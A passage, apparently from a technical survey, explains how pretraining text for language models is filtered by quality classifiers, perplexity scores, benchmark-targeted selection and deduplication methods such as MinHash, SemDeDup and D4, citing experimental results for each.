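The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but its detailed results give 6%. Either figure is large for a filter that keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. The average score rose in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz checked.

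Part of the problem may come from the large model whose ratings the classifier copies. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had students rate 100 pages with FineWeb-Edu's instructions, three students per page. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below Llama 3.1 70B's. The researchers had chosen pages where rewriting changed the classifier's score most, so the gap on ordinary pages is probably smaller.

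Rewriting may also change more than style. It may put a disorganised page in order, for example, and the rating instructions give credit for coherence. Reworded text can also be better training material. Nemotron-CC contains 1.9 trillion tokens of web text that a model reworded. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter models separately on the reworded and original parts. The model trained on reworded text averaged 60.6 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.6 for the one trained on original text. The choice of pages explains some of that gap, because Nvidia reworded the best pages in five styles and the worst pages only once.

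A page's length can also influence its score. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained on them gave higher scores to short pages. This bias disappeared only when they trained the classifier with ordinary pages about as long as OpenOrca's documents. Changing which OpenOrca documents they used did not remove it.

A classifier can also act as a topic filter. According to *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how filters treat different kinds of websites, classifiers trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news and media sites. Nearly all the filters in the study also removed pages by organisations more often than pages by individuals, even on the same topic.

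In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a filter's benefit comes from the topics and formats it selects. They labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens by 24 topics, such as health or history, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. They trained models of 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens chosen in different ways. The FineWeb-Edu filter raised the average score on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.2%, and the DCLM fastText filter raised it to 55.1%.

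Copying FineWeb-Edu's mix of topics and formats, without its page-by-page scores, kept up to 84% of its gain. Copying the DCLM filter's mix did considerably worse, so that filter must respond to differences between pages of the same topic and format.

Changing the mix of topics raises scores on some tests and lowers them on others. FineWeb-Edu raised the MMLU score from 30.3% to 34.3% but lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5% to 56.0%. When Wettig and colleagues searched for the best mix for each test, the MMLU mix had far more science and technology, while the HellaSwag mix had more pages on home, hobbies and fashion, and many more tutorials.

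### When a strict filter does harm

If the score only partly measures what developers want, a strict enough filter should eventually make models worse. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) found this in an early experiment with the GPT-3 recipe. Gao trained a fastText classifier to separate OpenWebText2 from raw Common Crawl, then applied the recipe's random-draw rule at six levels of strictness, which discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. Gao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text, 40 GB, from each level.

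As the filter became stricter, average accuracy over 13 tests rose and then fell. Some tests stayed near chance or were too noisy to interpret, but on almost every test the strictest filter tried was not the best. GPT-3's filter was even stricter and discarded about 98.7% of the Common Crawl text.

Gao suggests that the reason is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. A high score may be a fair sign of good writing among ordinary pages, but more of the very highest-scoring pages resemble the classifier's examples of good text only in surface features.

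A second experiment supports part of this account. Gao trained another classifier to separate books from OpenWebText and applied it to the filtered text. The share of book-like pages stayed level until the first filter discarded about 60% of documents, then fell sharply. Pages resembling medical abstracts became scarce even earlier. A filter that recognised good writing in general should have raised the share of book-like pages, because junk does not resemble books.

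Li and colleagues, however, still got better results when they tightened their filter to keep only 10% of documents. They had chosen their classifier's good examples by benchmark results, so its scores were probably already closer to what the benchmarks measure.

### Selecting text to match the tests

Mizrahi and colleagues, also at Apple, made this matching explicit with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR. It works in these steps:

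1. Take more than 14,000 example questions from the benchmarks' training sets, join each to its answer and compute an embedding for each.
2. Sample 10 million web pages, less than 0.1% of the pool, and compute their embeddings with the same model.
3. For each benchmark example, rank all 10 million pages by similarity. A page's score is the best rank that any example gives it.
4. Train a fastText classifier to separate the top 10% of these pages from the rest.
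5. Run the classifier over the whole pool and keep the top 10% of tokens.

To reach the top 10% of the sample, a page had to be among the roughly 200 pages nearest to at least one benchmark example. Scoring pages by their single best match gave a higher benchmark average (62.2) than scoring them by their mean similarity to all the examples (58.2).

Mizrahi and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, training fastText directly to tell benchmark examples from web pages. That classifier was 99.5% accurate, but the model trained on the text it chose scored only 59.7. BETR's classifier was only about 75% accurate but chose better text. Distinguishing a test question from a web page is easy, and a classifier trained to do it seems to learn little about which web pages are useful.

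They used the method with two separate targets. Core is a set of ten common benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, and Noncore is a set of 39 others. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters for 1.4 trillion tokens on text from DCLM-RefinedWeb, a pool of 24 trillion tokens that passed the RefinedWeb rules. The table gives average scores on both sets.

| Training text | Core (10 tests) | Noncore (39 tests) |
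|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pool | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| BETR aimed at Core | 66.5 | 44.2 |

Training on text selected for the ten Core tests gave the best result on those tests, and training on DCLM-Baseline would take about 1.8 times as much compute to match it. On the 39 other tests (Noncore), the same text came third, level with unfiltered text. Text selected this way from a second pool, Nemotron-CC, again came third on Noncore but scored 48.5, against 45.0 for unfiltered text. Selecting for a narrow set of tests therefore does not always cancel the benefit of filtering on other tests.

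Selecting text for a single benchmark makes the trade-off sharper. In shorter runs of 140 billion tokens, selecting text for MMLU raised the MMLU score from 27.4 to 53.0 and lowered the HellaSwag score from 56.1 to 50.8.

Mizrahi and colleagues also used BETR to select pages that resemble reputable sources instead of benchmarks. Without a filter, the Core average in the shorter runs was 56.0. Selecting pages similar to Wikipedia gave 55.9, and selecting pages similar to scientific papers from arXiv gave 52.6. Pages similar to a set of school mathematics problems gave 60.4, almost the same as the 60.2 for DCLM's mixture of instructions and Reddit answers. For these tests, similarity to questions with answers seems to matter more than similarity to respected writing.

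Different selection methods also disagree about which pages are best. The DCLM-Baseline classifier and the two BETR classifiers shared only 19% of their top documents. Three unrelated methods that each kept 10% would share about 1% or less, so the agreement is modest but greater than chance. In these comparisons, more overlap did not mean more similar models. The two BETR selections shared 47% of documents but produced models with different strengths, while DCLM-Baseline and the Noncore selection shared 32% and produced models with nearly identical averages on both sets of tests.

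Vocabulary alone accounts for some of these differences. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared how often each word appears in a training corpus and in a benchmark. They trained a separate 3.36-billion-parameter model on 60 billion tokens of each of C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. On all eight benchmarks they compared at this size, the corpus whose word frequencies best matched the benchmark's gave the highest accuracy. C4, the oldest of the three, beat the other two on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

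Kim and colleagues then selected the DCLM documents that best matched the vocabulary of seven tests. Accuracy on those seven tests rose each time they tightened the filter, from keeping 80% of documents down to keeping 20%. Accuracy on four other tests showed no trend.

Selecting text that resembles the tests also makes leaked test questions more likely to pass the filter. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, describes an experiment in which four quality classifiers ranked benchmark samples among a large collection of web documents. The classifiers that lead to more efficient training tended to rank the benchmark samples higher. If a filter keeps 10% of a pool, a leaked question that passes it makes up ten times as large a share of the training text as before. Leaks do not explain BETR's results, however. When Mizrahi and colleagues removed passages that overlapped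 with the test sets, the Core average changed only from 62.5 to 62.3, which is within the noise.

### What "quality" can mean

A page can be "high quality" because it is clean, because it suits a particular set of tests, or because it is written in a certain style. Cleanness is the most general criterion, since text with its words in random order is poor training material for almost any purpose. Suitability depends on which tests are used, as the HellaSwag and MMLU results show. Style matters when it makes text easier to learn from or closer to the format of a test, but selecting for style can also let in pages with poor content.

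A higher benchmark average is not enough to tell which of these produced it. Tests that played no part in choosing the text are more informative, but even Noncore does not fully meet that condition. Mizrahi and colleagues took it from the benchmark suite that Li and colleagues used to develop DCLM-Baseline, and they used all the available Noncore examples, including test questions, in their own Noncore selection.

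The cleanest comparison is therefore on Core's ten benchmarks, where the Noncore selection scored 1.7 points above the unfiltered pool and the selection aimed at Core scored 3.2 points above it. Roughly half of the gain was thus available without targeting these benchmarks.

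## How does filtering by perplexity work?

Filtering by perplexity uses a language model, called the reference model, to score each document. The model predicts the document one token at a time, and the size of its errors becomes the score, so a low score means that the text was easy to predict. This method needs no labelled examples, whereas a quality classifier can only look for text that resembles the examples its developers gave it.

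The score is the document's perplexity, the exponential of its mean loss per token. Suppose a document has four tokens, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02. The losses are the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities: 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 3.91. Their mean is 2.07, and the exponential of that is about 8. The table compares this document with two others, all with invented probabilities.

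| Text | Probabilities | Mean loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie notice | 0.9, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary sentence | 0.5, 0.25, 0.1, 0.02 | 2.07 | 8 |
| List of search keywords | 0.01, 0.001, 0.005, 0.002 | 5.76 | 316 |

The useful text is in the middle of the perplexity range, so a developer has to decide which part to keep. Scores for short texts are also noisy. If the last token of the ordinary sentence were a misspelt name with a probability of 0.0001, the sentence's perplexity would rise from 8 to 30.

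### Similarity to Wikipedia

*CCNet* introduced the first widely used perplexity filter in 2019. It uses perplexity to measure how much a page reads like Wikipedia. Its 5-gram model estimates each token's probability by counting which tokens followed the same four tokens in Wikipedia, and it uses shorter sequences when Wikipedia lacks the full one. The CCNet team trained a separate model for each of 48 languages. Scoring took only 13% of the processor time in the pipeline's main step, compared with 40% for removing duplicate paragraphs.

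Perplexities are not comparable across languages, partly because some Wikipedias are much larger than others. The team therefore set thresholds for each language that split its pages into three equal parts, called head (lowest perplexity), middle and tail. To check the ranking, they trained word vectors on each part and tested them on analogy puzzles. English vectors scored 77.9% when trained on the head, 74.2% on the middle and 62.0% on the tail. Polish vectors scored 65.3%, 62.8% and 59.9%.

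The high-perplexity tail contained keyword lists, but also valid text with a vocabulary unlike Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and specialised forums. The CCNet team therefore removed nothing by score and left the choice to users. Later filters modelled on CCNet usually keep the low-perplexity pages. The evidence for doing so was weak by today's standards, because it came from word vectors, which are much simpler than language models.

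### Which part of the range to keep

In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested which part of the perplexity range to keep. They took 7.6 billion tokens from the May 2022 Common Crawl snapshot, after rule-based filtering, and cut them into sequences of 2,048 tokens. They measured the perplexity of every sequence with neural reference models of 124 million to 52 billion parameters. For each reference model, they kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the data from the bottom, middle or top of the range. The middle 30% runs from the 35th to the 65th percentile.

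The experiment trained a new model of 124 million parameters on each selection and measured its perplexity on 266 million held-out tokens from the same snapshot. Every run lasted 33 billion tokens, or about 4.4 epochs of the full dataset, so training on half the data took almost nine passes over it, and training on a tenth took 44. The selections were therefore compared under much heavier repetition than in most pretraining.

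The lowest-perplexity text gave the worst results, and the larger the reference model, the worse they were. Keeping the middle 50% of the text, as scored by the 52-billion-parameter model, worked best and lowered test perplexity by 0.97% compared with using all the data. Keeping the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. These gains are small, since a 1% fall in perplexity is a fall of about 0.01 in loss. The largest reference model did 2.2% better than the smallest. A small reference model trained on Wikipedia did 0.69% better than one of the same size trained on Common Crawl, but even the Wikipedia model worked best when the researchers kept the middle 70% of the text, rather than favoring the most Wikipedia-like text as CCNet does.

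Marion and colleagues then repeated the comparison with models of 1.5 billion parameters, trained for only 7.6 billion tokens, or about five per parameter. Perplexity filtering improved test perplexity by up to 1.5% over no filtering, but some models trained on a random part of the data also beat the model trained on all of it. Random selection doesn't improve the quality of the text, so that difference probably comes from variation between runs or from some effect of repetition. Perplexity filtering still beat random selection at every retention rate, but part of its gain over the full dataset may not come from choosing better text.

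Random selection also did well when the smaller models were fine-tuned on six language-understanding tasks. On a test of recognising paraphrases, the best randomly pruned model scored 66.0%, the best perplexity-pruned one 65.4% and the unpruned one 64.3%. Repeated runs varied by about 2 points, so none of these differences is strong evidence that one model is better than another.

Two other scores, EL2N and memorisation, take more computation than perplexity but did no better than random selection on test perplexity. EL2N is the average distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct token. Memorisation is the share of the next 32 tokens that the model reproduces exactly after seeing the first 32.

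### Why the best part differs between corpora

The lowest-perplexity text is often poor because boilerplate and repetition are easy to predict. Terms of service, shipping policies and pages that repeat one phrase teach a model little that it has not already learned. The highest-perplexity text includes keyword lists, badly extracted pages and other text with no pattern to learn. Good but unusual writing can also be hard to predict, so the amount of useful text at the high end depends on how clean the corpus already is.

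Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) showed how much the choice of reference model matters in *Perplexed by Perplexity*. They used a small model of 125 million parameters, trained on 26 billion tokens from the corpus they wanted to filter. Because this model was trained on the same mixture of text that it scores, its perplexity score is closer to a measure of difficulty, whereas CCNet's score measures distance from Wikipedia.

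They compared the Pile, a collection of 22 sources in which general web pages make up 15.6%, with Dolma, of which 81.3% comes from Common Crawl. They kept the half of each dataset with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity and trained models of 1 billion parameters on it at about 20 tokens per parameter. The table gives average accuracy over 33 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

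| Text kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Lowest perplexity | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Highest perplexity | 15.62 | 14.52 |

Keeping the low-perplexity text hurt performance with both corpora, but the best text to keep was the high-perplexity part of the Pile and the medium-perplexity part of Dolma. Keeping the medium-perplexity part of the Pile was slightly worse than not filtering, so a setting tuned on one corpus can fail on another.

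The mix of sources probably explains this. In the Pile, keeping the half with the highest perplexity nearly doubled the share of general web text and cut scientific papers and code to a third or less. Code and papers follow strict conventions, which may be why the reference model predicted them easily. The Pile's creators had also chosen its sources by hand, so its high-perplexity text probably contained less garbage than Dolma's. In models of 3 billion parameters, the shift towards web text lowered scores on symbolic problem solving, such as arithmetic and logic, from 4.88 to 2.91 with the filtered Pile and from 4.40 to 3.30 with filtered Dolma.

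How much text was kept mattered less than which part of the perplexity range it came from. On Dolma, keeping 25%, 50% or 75% of the text around the median perplexity gave scores of 14.85, 15.35 and 14.82, all better than no filtering.

The gains held up well on the Pile but shrank on Dolma, the corpus closer to Common Crawl:

| Setting | Gain on the Pile | Gain on Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1.89 | 1.51 |
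| 3 billion parameters | 2.04 | 0.59 |
| 1 billion parameters, five times as many tokens | 1.74 | 0.84 |

On Dolma, both longer training and a larger model reduced the gain from filtering, but Ankner and colleagues ran each experiment only twice, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain. Filtering still helped when they limited the supply of text so that the unfiltered data had to be repeated up to twice.

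The study also casts doubt on Marion and colleagues' use of test perplexity to measure success. Filtering improved the 1-billion-parameter models' test scores but raised their perplexity on held-out text from the original corpus, from 7.83 to 8.51 on the Pile and from 13.53 to 14.33 on Dolma. A model trained on one part of a corpus naturally predicts the rest less well. Marion and colleagues' small improvements in test perplexity are therefore weak evidence of how well their models would answer questions.

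### The gap between two models

A single perplexity score cannot separate a good page from a bad one if both are equally hard to predict. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *ScalingFilter*, compare two reference models of different sizes instead. Their score, which they call the quality factor, is

quality factor = perplexity under the smaller model / perplexity under the larger model

One method divides a page's perplexity under a smaller model by its perplexity under a larger one and keeps the pages with the highest ratio. In an invented example, a clear explanation of photosynthesis might have a perplexity of 40 under the smaller model and 25 under the larger one, a ratio of 1.6. A cookie notice might score 1.13 and 1.10, a ratio of 1.03, because both models already predict it almost perfectly. A keyword list might score 316 and 300, a ratio of 1.05, because it has little pattern for the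 larger model to find. The ratio is low at both ends of the perplexity range, so this method doesn't require choosing a band of perplexities to keep.

The theoretical argument starts from scaling laws. As a compute budget C grows, the best model size grows as C^a. In the formula given earlier, a = α/(α + β), where α is the exponent for data and β the exponent for model size. Bi and colleagues found in 2024 that better datasets have a higher a, meaning that more of any extra compute should go into a larger model. Li, Wei and colleagues show that, if the other constants in the law stay fixed, a higher a implies a larger drop in loss between the two model sizes. They conclude that a large drop is a sign of good text. The argument has two weak points. The other constants change with the data in practice, and a result about whole datasets may not hold for single pages.

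The experiment used about 125 billion tokens of Common Crawl text. Each method kept 70% of the pages, and a model with 1.3 billion parameters was then trained on 25 billion tokens. The reference models were two versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, with 124 million and 774 million parameters.

| Method | Average accuracy, seven tests |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 48.18% |
| Middle 70% by perplexity | 50.15% |
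| Classifier in the style of GPT-3's | 50.65% |
| ScalingFilter | 51.27% |

The classifier here is the older design, which uses web pages linked from Reddit as good examples, rather than the stronger DCLM classifier. Li, Wei and colleagues present their method as free of any reference dataset, but it uses GPT-2, which was trained on pages linked from Reddit. When they replaced GPT-2 with two models trained on unfiltered Common Crawl, the average fell to 50.30%, barely above plain perplexity filtering. With models trained on Wikipedia, it was 51.12%. Much of the method's advantage may therefore come from the curated text used to train its reference models.

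### Losses that predict benchmark scores

Two other methods compare many existing models to find the text that best distinguishes strong models from weak ones. The hypothesis is that if strong models predict a certain kind of page much better than weak models do, training on such pages should help a new model become strong. However, a correlation across existing models does not show that training on the text causes better scores.

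Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, measured the loss of 90 public models on pages from 9,841 websites. For each website j they calculated

γ_j = Σ sign(y_k − y_l) × (rank_j(k) − rank_j(l)), summed over all pairs of models k and l

y_k is model k's error rate on the target benchmarks, and rank_j(k) is the rank of its loss on website j among all the models, from lowest to highest. The sum is large and positive if the models that make more benchmark errors also have higher losses on that website. Using ranks instead of raw losses keeps one outlying loss from dominating the sum. The researchers then took all the text from the websites with the highest γ, in descending order, until they had enough tokens, and trained a fastText classifier to tell the chosen text from the rest. The classifier can score individual pages, including those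 from websites outside the sample.

In the first tests, the researchers trained models of 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens and ranked seven methods on eight benchmarks, where 1 is best. Perplexity correlations had an average rank of 1.75, compared with 3.75 for no selection. The DCLM classifier averaged 1.375, but only after the researchers matched the language of the text to each benchmark by hand. Half the benchmarks were not in English, so any method that could find text in the right language had an advantage.

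Many selection methods appear to work only in their inventors' own set-up, so Thrush and colleagues published their plan for larger tests before running them. They used models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and text from the DCLM pool. The method gave consistent gains that grew with model size when it replaced the whole filtering pipeline, but no gain when it replaced only the final classifier, after rules and deduplication. There had been signs of this in the correlations, which ranged from −0.07 to 0.32 in the raw pool but were nearly all between 0.29 and 0.33 in the filtered pool, so the method had little basis there for choosing one website over another.

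Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, had more success on a similar filtered pool with a related method called PreSelect. They sort N models from the weakest to the strongest by benchmark average and calculate each document's "predictive strength":

S = (number of pairs in which the weaker model has the higher loss) / (N(N − 1)/2)

Suppose the weakest of three models has a loss of 2.9 on a document, the middle one 2.5 and the strongest 2.6. The stronger model has the lower loss in two of the three pairs, so S is 0.67. S is 1 when ordering the models from highest to lowest loss matches their order from weakest to strongest on the benchmarks.

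They calculated S for 900,000 documents, 300 from each of the 3,000 most common websites, using six models from Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 families. They then trained a fastText classifier on about 200,000 documents with the highest scores and 200,000 with the lowest, and used it to select 10% of the pool. A model of 1 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens of the selected text averaged 33.4 on seven tests, compared with 28.1 for random text. A model trained on the entire pool of 300 billion tokens reached only 31.3. The advantage over random selection was 2.8 points at 400 million parameters, 5.3 at 1 billion and 4.8 at 3 billion. On a wider set of 15 tests, the gain at 1 billion parameters was 3.1 points, so the seven-test averages somewhat overstate the benefit.

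Two differences probably explain why PreSelect found a gain where perplexity correlations did not. First, PreSelect scores documents, whereas the main version of the earlier method scores whole websites, which mix good and bad pages. When Shum and colleagues ran the website-level method on their own pool, it gained only 1.2 points over random selection. Second, PreSelect uses models from a single developer. Shum and colleagues report that in early trials with models from different families, the selected text was no better than random, perhaps because each family responds differently to the wording of test questions.

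PreSelect increased Wikipedia's share of characters from 0.36% in the pool to 3.12% in the selected text. It also made fan fiction and erotic story sites more common, so its selection is not what most people would call high quality. Stories may help because several of the tests involve following a passage, though the experiments do not isolate that effect. Like the benchmark-matched selection described earlier, PreSelect selects text suited to whatever its chosen benchmarks measure.

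### Where perplexity stands against classifiers

Perplexity alone is now a weaker filter than learned classifiers. In Shum and colleagues' 2025 tests, keeping low-perplexity pages gained 1.0 point over random selection, while the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers gained about 3. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC team applied its perplexity filter only to lower-quality text, and the 2026 FLUX and Beam pipelines both score pages with learned classifiers.

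Neural reference models also need far more computation than fastText. By the same estimate as for classifiers, scoring an average page takes about 300 billion operations with Ankner and colleagues' small model, 2.2 trillion with ScalingFilter's pair and 125 trillion with Marion and colleagues' largest model, compared with about 200,000 for fastText. Perplexity correlations and PreSelect avoid most of this computation by measuring losses only on a sample. Both use perplexity to create labels for a fastText classifier, which then does the filtering, so they differ from DCLM-Baseline mainly in how they find their good examples.

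## How do deduplication and embedding methods choose documents?

Deduplication compares pages with one another, so whether it keeps a page depends on what else is in the pool, whereas classifiers and perplexity filters score each page separately. The simplest form of deduplication looks for identical text. Embedding methods can also find pages that give the same content in different words, reduce the number of pages on overrepresented topics, or group similar pages so that a large model can judge them together.

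### Exact and fuzzy copies

Exact deduplication uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number. Identical texts always produce the same number, so a program can read through the pool once, store each page's number and drop any later page whose number is already stored. Changing a single character changes the number, so if two copies of a news article have different dates at the top, the program keeps both.

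Fuzzy deduplication catches such near copies by measuring how much wording two pages share. It cuts each page into shingles, which are overlapping runs of k characters or words. In an example from Leskovec's *Mining Massive Datasets*, the string "abcab" has the shingles ab, bc and ca for k = 2. The Jaccard similarity of two pages is the number of shingles that both contain, divided by the number that at least one contains. Two pages with 1,000 shingles each and 800 in common have a similarity of 800/1,200, or 0.67.

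Nobody can compute this for every pair, because a pool of a billion pages has about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. MinHash avoids most of the work:

1. Apply a hash function to every shingle on a page and keep only the smallest result.
2. Repeat with other hash functions, for example 100 in all, to get a signature of 100 numbers per page.
3. Divide each signature into b bands of r numbers.
4. Treat two pages as likely copies if they agree on every number in at least one band.

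A single pair of smallest hashes agrees with a probability equal to the Jaccard similarity s, as Schönhuth (2023), in *Finding Similar Items II*, explains. Every shingle in the two pages combined is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the pages agree only if that shingle occurs in both. A band of r numbers therefore matches with probability s^r. All b bands fail to match with probability (1 − s^r)^b, so the chance of catching the pair is

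P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

The table shows this calculation for two settings. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues used the second in experiments on web text (*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, 2025).

| Similarity of the two pages | 20 bands of 5 | 14 bands of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 18.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 13.2% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 86.7% |

Longer bands make the test stricter and more bands make it more lenient, so two developers who both report "fuzzy deduplication" may have removed quite different amounts of text.

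According to *SEDD* (2025), copies waste computation, and near copies that appear in both the training text and a test set inflate the test score. Copies can also make a model worse. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on text from FineWeb-Edu. In each run, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once and 10% from a smaller set that appeared many times. Loss on held-out text was highest when the number of copies was moderate. Repeating a tiny set thousands of times or a large set a few times did less harm. For the largest model, trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, the worst case was around 155 copies of a set of 4.5 million tokens. A run without copies would reach the same loss with 67% of the compute.

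The 67% is a rough figure because it comes from a scaling law fitted to only six runs, but the worst case raised the loss in every setting, by 1.0% to 4.2%. The most harmful number of copies was about 1,400 for the smallest model and fell almost in inverse proportion to model size. If that trend continued, the number would be about eight at 7 billion parameters, which is twenty times the size of the largest model in the experiment.

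### Copies in meaning

MinHash misses pages that share content but little wording. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, a method from Meta, search for these semantic duplicates with embeddings:

1. Run each page through OPT, an open language model from Meta, in its 125-million-parameter version, and take its internal representation of the last token as the page's embedding.
2. Sort the embeddings into 11,000 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each page to the nearest cluster centre and then moves each centre to the average of its pages.
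3. Within each cluster, calculate the cosine similarity of every pair. It is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
4. Count pairs above a threshold as duplicates. From each group of duplicates, keep the page least similar to the cluster's centre.

Comparing pages only within clusters cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of about 11,000 if the clusters are of equal size. Abbas and colleagues chose how much text to keep, then adjusted the similarity threshold on a tenth of the clusters until it gave that amount, rather than deciding how similar two duplicates must be. At strict thresholds, the method found templates in which only a place or a name changed, but at looser ones it began to drop differently worded advertisements for Nike shoes.

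The SemDeDup paper tested its method on C4 with models of 125 million parameters. When both methods removed about 4% of the text, SemDeDup did no better than fuzzy deduplication. It helped when it removed more: a model trained on 80% of the text, with some of it repeated, needed 5% less compute to match the perplexity of a model trained on all of it. Stricter selections saved 10–15%. On a collection of captioned images, SemDeDup removed half the data with almost no loss of accuracy. C4 had less to remove because its own rules had already deleted repeated three-sentence passages.

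A single similarity cutoff treats a pair of documents just above it as copies and a pair just below it as unrelated. *CuraWeb* (2026), whose pipeline runs fuzzy deduplication first and embeddings second, reports that some clusters of web pages contain hundreds of thousands of documents, of which up to 99.96% are duplicates. Those clusters don't need a finely tuned threshold. For pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.90 and 1.00, the pipeline replaces the cutoff with a weighted vote, which the paper reports saves many technical documents that a fixed threshold of 0.95 would delete.

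What counts as a duplicate may also depend on the model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) measured the direction in which each document would push a model's parameters during training. In weak models, the directions for a page and its translation were no more alike than those for two unrelated English pages. In stronger models they were clearly similar, so a translation acts more like a second copy. The paper also embedded about 190 million documents from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. As the sample grew, each document's nearest neighbour moved closer, slowly up to a million documents and much faster beyond 10 million. These results suggest that a larger run would contain more semantic duplicates and that each one would do more harm. The direct evidence for that harm is thin, because the paper's training experiments used models of at most 344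 million parameters and exact copies rather than semantic ones.

### D4: removing the most typical pages

Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023), also at Meta, extended SemDeDup in *D4* after inspecting clusters of web pages. In many clusters, the pages all followed one template. One cluster held near-identical entries for suspended Californian companies, and another held descriptions of Indian villages that differed only in names and numbers.

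Such clusters interfere with SSL Prototypes, a method from image research that drops the items nearest to their cluster's centre because typical items should teach a model least. If a template has taken over a cluster, its centre no longer represents a topic. D4 therefore removes the templates before it looks for typical pages:

1. Remove near copies with MinHash.
2. Remove 25% of the remaining documents with SemDeDup.
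3. Cluster the documents again.
4. Drop the documents nearest to the new centres until the target share is left.

To keep a quarter of all documents, the last step keeps a third of those that reach it. Results were clearly worse without the second clustering.

Tirumala and colleagues started from five Common Crawl snapshots processed with the CCNet pipeline. They trained models at four sizes and compared D4 with random selection at the same number of training tokens, so a stricter selection needed a larger pool of source text.

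| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 2 billion | 250 |
| 125 million | 3 billion | 24 |
| 1.3 billion | 40 billion | 31 |
| 6.7 billion | 100 billion | 15 |

D4 lowered perplexity on text that did not come from web crawls at every model size, and the reduction in training steps grew with model size. The 6.7-billion-parameter model needed about 20% fewer training steps to match the final perplexity of a baseline trained on randomly selected text, and its average accuracy on 16 tests was about 2% higher. The results at this size come from only one training run, compared with three for each smaller model.

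Those 20% amount to about 4,300 GPU hours. Embedding the pool of 400 billion tokens took 888 GPU hours, so the net saving was 3,412, or about 16% of the baseline's compute. Tirumala and colleagues estimate net savings of 20% for a 65-billion-parameter model and 22% for a 175-billion-parameter model, but these are extrapolations from much smaller models.

D4 worsened perplexity on held-out web text, as Ankner and colleagues' perplexity filter did. The held-out pages lay close to the typical training pages that D4 had removed. Tirumala and colleagues gave the worse perplexity little weight because, among the 1.3-billion-parameter models, those that predicted web text better did slightly worse on the 16 tests.

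D4 worked better with embeddings from a small sentence-comparison model than with OPT's when the selected text was used to train models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, but worse at 6.7 billion, so tuning on small models alone would have led to the wrong choice for the larger one. The sentence model's embeddings led D4 to drop too many long documents, probably because that model was trained on few long texts and processed only the beginning of each page.

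### Coverage or quality

D4 thins out clusters, and a page's treatment depends on where k-means happens to draw the boundaries. Density sampling, which Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, developed at Google DeepMind, measures crowding directly. For each document y it adds up a similarity to every document x in the dataset:

density(y) = Σ k(x, y)

The function k is large when two embeddings are close and falls towards zero as they move apart. The method keeps documents with a probability inversely proportional to their density. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 near-identical product pages and one page about a beetle, and k is 1 for near-identical pages and 0 otherwise. Each product page has a density of 1,000 and the beetle page has a density of 1, so the sampler is 1,000 times as likely to pick the beetle page as any particular product page. An approximation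 avoids comparing every pair of documents. Density sampling does not measure quality, and a unique page of gibberish also has a low density.

Sachdeva and colleagues' other method, Ask-LLM, selects only for quality. It asks an instruction-following language model whether a page would be informative for pretraining. The prompt describes a good page as well formatted, with some usable knowledge of the world and nothing harmful. Each page's score is the probability the model assigns to "yes", and the method keeps the highest-scoring pages.

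They compared the methods on C4, which they count as 184 billion tokens. They trained two versions of Google's T5, using 524 billion tokens for every run, so training went through a 20% selection about 14 times and the full dataset about three times. Their main measure is the share of the gap to the next larger model that a selection closes, averaged over 111 tasks. A value of 100% means the model matches the next size up, and a negative value means the selection did worse than the full dataset.

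| Selection from C4 | Share kept | T5-Small (60 million parameters) | T5-Large (800 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | −0.2% | −6.5% |
| Density sampling | 20% | −2.1% | 2.8% |
| SemDeDup | 25% | −4.5% | −20.5% |
| SSL Prototypes | 25% | −8.0% | 0.2% |
| Perplexity filter | 20% | −7.8% | −32.7% |
| Ask-LLM | 20% | 4.2% | 33.0% |

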